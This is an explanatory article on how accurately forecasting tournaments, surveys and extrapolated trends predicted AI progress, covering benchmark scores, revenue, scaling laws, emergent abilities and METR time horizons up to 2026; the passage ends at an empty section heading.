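The best MATH score when the contest opened was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to nearly double within a year, but it rose sevenfold. They had considered any score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The MMLU result was also far out in the tail of their forecast distribution. Their forecasts for the other two benchmarks were reasonably accurate, though a little too optimistic on the altered photographs.

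Steinhardt reviewed the contest a year later and considered possible excuses for the forecasters. The deadline is a weak excuse for the MATH forecast, because they had not expected a score above 50% until about June 2025. They would still have looked much better with a deadline one day earlier, since the record score came out on the day the forecasts fell due. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may explain why the MMLU result fell outside their range. For MATH, however, Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety worked without such a limit and gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50% by 2026.

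The forecasters had early MATH scores from only a handful of models, none of which used the step-by-step working that later raised scores so much. The paper that introduced the benchmark had said that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. With so few results, a much wider range would have been sensible, even for someone who thought 13% was the most likely score.

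Machine-learning researchers might have done even worse than the forecasters. Steinhardt had been surprised by how fast the forecasters expected MATH scores to rise, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. That is one person's impression, since hardly any researchers had written down a forecast. In mid-2022 he recorded his own forecasts for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Both were near the middle, so he had apparently learned from the first round, although two results are limited evidence.

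### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, which offered prize money for good forecasts. Forecasters had to predict between six months and more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had a clear outcome. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compared these outcomes with the site's combined forecasts at the time each question closed. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing hardware (such as the performance of graphics chips per dollar), the number of new research papers in a field, and economic figures such as the market value of technology companies.

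To look for bias, Prieto noted where each outcome fell in the crowd's distribution. If the crowd had given an 80% chance to values below the actual outcome, that outcome was at the 80th percentile. With unbiased forecasts, about a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution. Outcomes were spread about that evenly across all 69 questions, but not within each subject. Benchmark scores tended to be higher than the crowd expected, while hardware figures and paper counts tended to be lower. Economic figures were also slightly lower than expected, but chance could explain this.

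Prieto suggested that AI might be advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lag behind, but he gave several reasons to doubt this. The biggest misses on hardware came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, which he attributed to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Another hardware measure was the total computing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations unrelated to most AI work. Paper counts over six months may depend on when conferences set their deadlines. The underestimates on benchmarks are therefore more informative than the overestimates elsewhere. Prieto was 80% confident that the underestimates reflected a real bias, though he thought forecasters had probably begun to correct it.

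He measured accuracy with a logarithmic score, for which higher is better:

score = log₂(p(x) / u(x))

Here x is the outcome, p(x) is the probability density the crowd gave it, and u(x) is the density under a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the permitted range (on a logarithmic scale for some questions). A score of 0 means the crowd did no better than the even spread, and a score of 1 means it put twice as much density on the right answer. The crowd's average on the AI questions was 0.701, or about 1.6 times the density of the even spread. Across all Metaculus questions with numerical answers, the average was 2.17, or about 4.5 times. About 30% of the AI forecasts scored zero or less.

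Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus objected that this makes the forecasters look worse than they were. Many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their outcome, which is unusual for the site. He added that even a perfect forecast often scores below zero. For example, a forecast that gives the exact odds for the sum of two dice will beat an even spread over the eleven possible sums only two thirds of the time, because the other throws give unlikely sums. Prieto accepted both points. But within the tournament he found no drop in accuracy on questions that closed longer before their outcome, so the early closing dates may not explain much.

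Having more forecasters didn't improve accuracy either, at least between 25 and 100 people per question. In a smaller set of questions that Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020, some of its best forecasters and AI safety experts scored an average of 1.766 on the numerical questions. Those participants may have been better than the tournament's, or the questions easier. Most of the tournament's outcomes date from before ChatGPT's release or shortly after it, so they don't cover the years when progress on benchmarks was fastest.

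### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They discussed their forecasts in teams over four stages. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the two groups would converge, but on most of the risks they did not.

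Participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, on subjects including AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY, one of the AI benchmarks, tests comprehension of long texts.

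| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' figures for the three benchmarks are not bad. Events with a 25% chance happen often, and Steinhardt thought the tournament's machine-learning researchers had done reasonably well on MATH and MMLU. The superforecasters' figures are harder to defend. Still, the four surprises are not independent, because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models would improve, and anyone wrong about that would be wrong on every line of the table.

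The Olympiad is an annual mathematics contest for the world's best school pupils, with six problems that require written proofs. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, although all of them failed to solve problem 6, which is usually the hardest (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). At the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, several systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42.

The two groups have similar Brier scores on this question. The experts' forecast of 8.6% gets a penalty of (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84, and the superforecasters' 2.3% gets 0.95. Both scores are very poor, though both would have been almost perfect if the medal had come a year or two later. On the logarithmic score, the experts lead by 1.9 points because they gave the outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The size of the experts' lead therefore depends a good deal on the scoring rule.

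### What else the tournament found

The experts had no such lead across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles of participants, and chance could easily produce a gap that size. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the 3rd percentile.

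On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters, and both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, compared with forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts.

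In both fields, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which was right for AI and wrong for climate technology. The experts may have forecast AI better because they understood language models, or partly because they tend to expect rapid progress in their own subject. The tournament had too few questions of each kind to distinguish between these explanations.

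Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always forecasts "no nuclear attack this year" will score well in most years but will never warn of an attack. The no-change method would have done very badly on the MATH benchmark, so its good overall result is weak evidence that it is a sensible way to forecast AI.

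The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile of forecasters to about the 84th. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but no evidence that it beat continuing the trend. Taking a median reduces error when some people guess too high and others too low, but on the AI questions nearly everyone erred in the same direction, which a median can't correct.

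The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-run risk deserved more trust. If the people who forecast best over three years had also been the most worried about human extinction, for example, that would have been a reason to take the worry more seriously. But the correlations between accuracy and views on the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The results therefore did not resolve the disagreement about long-run risk, and 38 questions, only some of them about AI, were unlikely to do so.

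More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Another is how much the most expensive training run will cost, which both groups put at only about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate in 2023 and expected a $1 billion run by 2025. If costs rise by a factor of 3.5 a year, as they have in recent years, they go from $100 million to over $1 billion in two years. The experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters, so the discussion probably made their forecasts less accurate.

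### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI developments, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 that asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 and ranked them on a public leaderboard. It recruited most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and social media, so they were not a representative sample. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

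Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. In the table, RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches a reference solution by human experts. The last line gives the share of Americans in Gallup polls who name advances in computers and technology as the country's most important problem.

| Question | Value in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
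|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Their forecasts were far better than those in the 2021 contest. Their task was easier, since they looked only a year ahead and most of the benchmarks already had a few rising scores. They also belonged to a part of the AI world that assumes progress will be rapid, and this assumption was right for 2025.

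The median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was nearly perfect partly by luck. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), o3 scored 24% while the survey was open, which was already higher than the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before OpenAI announced that score. Their forecasts were much too low, those of people who answered afterwards were a little too high, and the errors partly offset each other in the combined median.

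Other lines also raise smaller doubts. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems, and the organisers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025. On Cybench, AI Digest did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45%, so the survey showed an outdated baseline. Some respondents also thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because doing so might attract unwelcome scrutiny.

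The group's forecast was too high on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Respondents argued that coding suited reasoning models, that companies trained hard for this test, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they pass the halfway mark. Epoch AI considered these arguments sound and could not really explain the miss. OpenAI later found faulty tests in the benchmark, so the forecast of 88% may have been too high because of those faults rather than because respondents overestimated the models' ability.

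### Why the revenue forecast was too low

The respondents' forecast of AI companies' revenue was off by a factor of 1.9, even though it was only a year ahead. Epoch AI considered whether respondents had confused annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) with full-year revenue, which would be lower in a growing business, but found little sign of this. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two referred to full-year revenue, and the rest were vague.

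The forecasts were too low partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The $4.7 billion it gave used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the three companies' combined figure was probably about $6.4 billion. Anyone who took $4.7 billion as the year-end value and answered $16 billion expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, which accounts for the rest of the error. By this arithmetic, the old starting figure and the underestimated growth contributed about equally. However, many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to only double or triple each year, which would make underestimated growth the larger cause.

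The survey also showed respondents OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, which may have made $16 billion for all three companies seem bold enough. Respondents also had less data to extrapolate from than they did for benchmarks, which have a series of published scores, because private companies' revenue becomes public through occasional leaks and announcements.

Over a third of those who answered a question also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 87% of these ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench, and only 58% for revenue. Respondents were therefore too confident about revenue, as well as forecasting it too low.

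They overestimated, however, how much public concern about technology would grow. They expected the share of Americans who called technology the country's top problem to more than quadruple, but it rose by perhaps half. Some had expected job losses or worries about AI safety to alarm the public during 2025. People who spend much of their time thinking about AI may easily overestimate how much others think about it.

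Forecasts about dangerous capabilities had mixed results. OpenAI rates its own models' capabilities in several risky areas, and respondents gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for autonomous action and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The resolution of the weapons question is debatable, because OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025 and AI Digest originally planned to leave the question unresolved.

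Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. The three staff members of the AI Futures Project who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the organisation's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The AI Futures Project is known for forecasting very rapid progress. Its staff did particularly well on Cybench, where progress was faster than respondents overall expected, and on public concern, which rose more slowly than expected. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress. The AI Futures Project and AI Digest held a new survey in January 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its forecasts are for the end of 2026, so it can't be fully scored until then.

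### The LEAP panel, 2025–2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since the summer of 2025 and plans to continue for three years in total. Each month the institute asks AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy researchers new questions, and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the general public. Because it keeps the same panel, it can also track how their views change.

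Few LEAP questions have come due, but results have already exceeded several forecasts for the end of 2026. Benjamin Todd, a panel member, checked his own forecasts and those of the three groups in October 2026. He had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists expected. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average of all three groups. The best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

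The panel also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, projected $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was making around $65 billion. Todd thinks only his own forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, may prove too high.

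Other forecasts were closer. Most panellists expected workers to use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. Of the five formal forecasts Todd scores, three were within the ranges he gave and two were much too low.

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over these 18 months. He is probably right about benchmarks and revenue, but scoring forecasts before their deadline makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. If the best score in June is 50%, a forecast of 30% by December has already failed, but nobody can call a forecast of 90% wrong until December. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, although he included some that make him look bad.

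The panel's more recent forecasts still look cautious. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how METR's time horizon at 80% success would develop. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the medians.

| Forecast, April–May 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
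| Year in which the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The longest 80% horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. At the pace of the preceding two years, a doubling about every four months, it would have reached about 6 hours by the end of December, which is what Todd predicted. The three groups expected little more than one doubling. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already within the groups' range with more than seven months left. The panellists seem to have expected the trend to slow down. An odd benchmark or a lack of data does not explain their forecasts, since METR publishes the whole series.

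By the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected slightly faster AI progress than the experts did. In the 2022 tournament, they had given AI's achievements less than half the probability that the experts had. They now expected the 8-hour horizon two years earlier than the experts did. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, their median date for it was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform a professional who is better than about 90% of their colleagues, in every occupation that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost.

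The superforecasters had also revised their views more than the experts or the public. In 2025 and again in 2026, panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters are known partly for updating readily on new evidence, and they had more reason to update than the experts did. The public still expects the slowest progress.

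No data can resolve questions like these for many years, and some will never have an objective answer. For AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked when most LEAP panellists would agree that it exists, which makes the forecast about other forecasters' opinions rather than about technology. Readers can easily confuse the two. The institute had to revise its first report on the panel and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after a blogger known as titotal pointed out an error in how it had presented a question of this kind.

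## How well extrapolated trends have predicted progress

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a method that just continued existing trends. The method's accuracy depends on which trend it continues. The most regular trend in deep learning is in a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, but few people outside a laboratory care about loss. Trends in test scores and task lengths are more useful but less regular, and a forecast of when AI will match people has to combine several uncertain trends.

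### The scaling law for loss

Scaling laws relate this loss to a model's size, data and training compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss follows a power law in each of these. When the other two are plentiful, each doubling of one lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, which was about 5% for the number of parameters.

The most widely used formula, the one Ho and colleagues started from, comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

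L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models with different numbers of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and fitted their loss with the equation L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) gives the usual interpretation that E measures the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of text. Even a perfect predictor can't determine which of several good words a writer will pick. The term A / N^α is the error from approximating the patterns in language with only N parameters. B / D^β is the error from having seen a limited amount of text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that model size and the amount of text have to stay in balance because extra text mostly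 repeats patterns that a small model can't represent, and extra parameters in a large model stay undertrained if there is too little text.

To predict a large model, researchers train several small ones and extend the curve. They often use a simpler formula with compute C as the only input:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the floor, and A and α are fitted again. Suppose three small models, each trained with 100 times the compute of the one before, reach losses of 3.7, 2.7 and 2.2. The improvement halved from 1.0 to 0.5, so the next hundredfold increase in compute should lower the loss by 0.25, to 1.95. The remaining improvements (0.25, 0.125 and so on) add up to 0.5, so the floor is 0.5 below 2.2, or 1.7. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the part of the loss above the floor forms a straight line, and the forecast extends that line.

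The formula was fitted to results, not derived from an accepted theory. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that small transformers also follow power laws when they learn to predict random walks on a random network of 8,000 points. Those data contain no power laws, so the pattern can't simply be a by-product of how language is distributed. The fitted constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024, they got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. The formula also assumes that the model is trained on each text only once. For repeated text, researchers have to replace D with a smaller effective amount, as *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes.

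### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan's team had used its fitted curves to recommend that a developer with ten times as much compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 and its early competitors followed this pattern, with very large models trained on relatively little text.

Hoffmann's team found that a model's parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, each by a factor of about 3.2 when compute increases tenfold. They tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size.

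| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Error from size | Error from data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size hurt its performance slightly compared with Gopher's, but training on more text more than made up for this. It beat Gopher on nearly every test, scoring about 67.5% on MMLU against Gopher's 60%.

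Hoffmann's team traced the mistake partly to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments during training, which developers normally reduce towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had not matched this reduction to each run's length, which made its short runs look worse than they needed to. The curves still fitted the data very well, so the fit did not reveal the problem. The general forecast that larger training runs would keep lowering the loss held up, but the advice on how to build the larger model was wrong, and following it probably wasted a good deal of computation for two years.

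### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, measured their loss on its own code, which was not in the training data, and fitted a power law with a floor to the results. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs from the HumanEval benchmark, and registered the forecast before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 100%, so progress is visible even while a model fails nearly every time. OpenAI published the curve for one group, and it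 fits GPT-4's result very well. OpenAI reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

OpenAI cited a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example of something hard to predict. The task came from a contest that offered prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse. The model reads about a bet and has to say whether taking it was a good decision. Someone might accept a 90% chance of losing $900 for a 10% chance of winning $10, and happen to win. Taking the bet was still a bad decision, but among earlier models, the larger ones were more likely to judge such bets by their outcome. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a decline in performance when it actually improved.

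These results are impressive for loss and encouraging for programming. But OpenAI chose which predictions to publish, and outsiders can't reproduce them because the company did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Loss is comparatively easy to predict because it is averaged over an enormous number of tokens, so small gains on many of them produce a smooth curve. An ability may depend on very few tokens. Between Gopher and Chinchilla, the predicted loss fell by only 0.06, while the MMLU score rose by more than seven points. The loss formula provides no way to calculate the change in score from the change in loss.

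Some abilities also seemed to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped.

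Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule creates the jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all n tokens are right, its expected score is roughly pⁿ. For answers of ten tokens this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Share of answers entirely right |
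|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a scoring rule gives no credit for partly correct answers, a model can improve steadily while its score stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up. Schaeffer's team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, and these jumps, known as emergent abilities, largely disappeared. Over 92% of the emergent abilities they found on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice rule that gives credit only if the right option ranks first. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough measure.

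Wei's team had already considered this explanation. On three BIG-Bench tasks, the jump remained under every available metric, including several that give partial credit, so exact matching could not fully explain it. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues objected that one of the smooth metrics, the Brier score, can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. For a multiple-choice question, the score adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. On a test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on the first option averages 1.5, while one that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75.

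Du's team plotted abilities against pretraining loss instead of model size. Performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, then improved, even under continuous metrics. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This would make the timing of new abilities more predictable, since loss is predictable, but a forecaster would still need to know the threshold, which can't be found from models whose loss is still above it.

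Predicting a model's score on a multiple-choice test also requires predicting the probabilities it gives to the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the main reason such scores are hard to predict. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 10% in a smaller model to 20% in a larger one, while the probability of the most likely wrong answer rises from 5% to 25%. The larger model will then miss a question that the smaller one got right.

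Schaeffer's team made a convincing case that many of the famous jumps came from the choice of metric. That helps a forecaster only if a smooth metric is available beforehand and is informative about the ability in question. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that choosing a metric also means deciding what counts as mastering a task. A sum with nine of ten digits right is close to correct as a string of characters, but useless to an accountant. The strict score, which counts only fully correct answers, is the relevant one for predicting when a model will be able to do the accounts, and it can still rise very quickly.

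### Predicting scores from other scores

Later researchers tried to avoid inferring ability from loss by relating abilities to one another. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did this with about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They found that a single weighted combination of each model's scores explained about 80% of the variation across benchmarks. Scores on a new task were a smooth, S-shaped function of a few such combinations, including on some tasks that others had called emergent. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its results on ordinary tests.

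This works once a model exists and someone has tested it. Forecasting a future model also requires predicting its general ability. In the same year, David Owen found that compute predicts a model's average score on BIG-Bench fairly well but not its scores on individual tasks, which are usually what a forecaster wants to know.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, therefore tested six ways to forecast the best models' scores, using 38 models whose results they already knew. They fitted each method to older models and checked it on newer ones. Predicting a score directly from the release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. The error fell to 8.2 points when they first predicted a combined ability score like Ruan's, and to 9.5 when they used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of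 two models' answers. They chose Elo because it was available for nearly all leading models:

Elo = c × date + d

score = σ(e × Elo + f)

The constants c, d, e and f come from the fit, and σ keeps the score between 0 and 1. In February 2025, these formulas were used to predict scores on three benchmarks in January 2026. One set of forecasts assumed a simple agent with three tools, and the other assumed the best published setups. The setup greatly affects scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, fixed about 33% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent and 62% with the best setup.

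| Benchmark | Forecast, simple agent | Forecast, best setup | AI Digest survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecasts for the best setup were six points too high on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps partly because of its faulty tests, and 16 points too low on Cybench. They were about as accurate as the responses to AI Digest's survey a few weeks earlier, and erred in the same directions. The formula's forecast for RE-Bench was much less accurate. The predicted date for a score of 1, the level of the human experts' solutions, was around December 2026, but a model reached that score at least a year earlier. The comparison is a bit unfair because METR had put little effort into the agents that produced the RE-Bench data. The result also fell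 within the forecast's 95% interval, but that interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to rule out much.

Pimpale's team had warned that the forecasts might be too low, because nearly all the models in the fit predated the training methods behind o1. The tests on past models could not have shown this, because some covered as little as two months and all came from a period when progress had mainly one source.

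### Extrapolating the time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, invites extrapolation because it has grown roughly exponentially. If it starts at h₀ and doubles every d days, then after t days it is:

h = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in late February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, in early February 2026. If the horizon had doubled every 207 days, about the pace METR reported in March 2025, it would have reached 60 × 2^(346/207) minutes, or 3.2 hours, by then, but METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

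METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also reports shorter doubling times, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, which give 6.2 and 14.8 hours for Opus 4.6. These were not forecasts made in February 2025. METR fitted both to data that run to the end of 2025, so they already include most of the growth they are supposed to predict. The start and end values also aren't quite comparable, because the 60 minutes date from January 2026, before METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the 12 hours come from after the correction. The correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, so the uncorrected figure for Opus 4.6 could have been as high as 15 hours, almost exactly what the 89-day doubling time gives.

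GPT-6 Astra, released in early September 2026, is a fairer test because METR had published the faster rates more than seven months earlier. The starting point this time is Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in late November 2025, 283 days before GPT-6 Astra.

| Doubling time | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.2 hours | 14 hours |
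| 131 days | 6.2 hours | 24 hours |
| 89 days | 14.8 hours | 48 hours |
| Measured | About 12 hours | About a work week, or 40 hours |

The 89-day rate comes closest in both columns. The Astra figure that Faisal reported is approximate and comes from METR's new set of longer tasks, so it shows only that the faster rates were closer than the slower ones.

Even the evidence on Opus 4.6 is less clear than the table suggests. Its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which corresponds to doubling times of 144 to 57 days when starting from 60 minutes. This rules out the 207-day rate but not the 131-day one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the tasks with public descriptions, about 15% of the total, lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would fit the 131-day rate better. Almost all of the difference came from a handful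 of machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

Better results on short tasks can also lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR altered its data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

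A forecaster in March 2025 could have made a better forecast than 3.2 hours. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. Extrapolating from that rate would have given about 5 to 14 hours for Opus 4.6. But only six data points supported the faster rate, so it was reasonable to prefer the long-term trend. *METR Time Horizons* also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. METR's November update shows no sign of that slowdown so far.

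Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, faced the same choice a year later. On 14 January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, which she raised slightly in case the recent speed-up was real. In February, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) and raised her guess to over 100 hours. Astra's horizon of a work week is between the two forecasts, close to the upper end of her January range. Her first forecast probably gave too little weight to the recent data, and her second may have given too much to one very noisy measurement, although the year is not over.

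### Small errors in a growth rate

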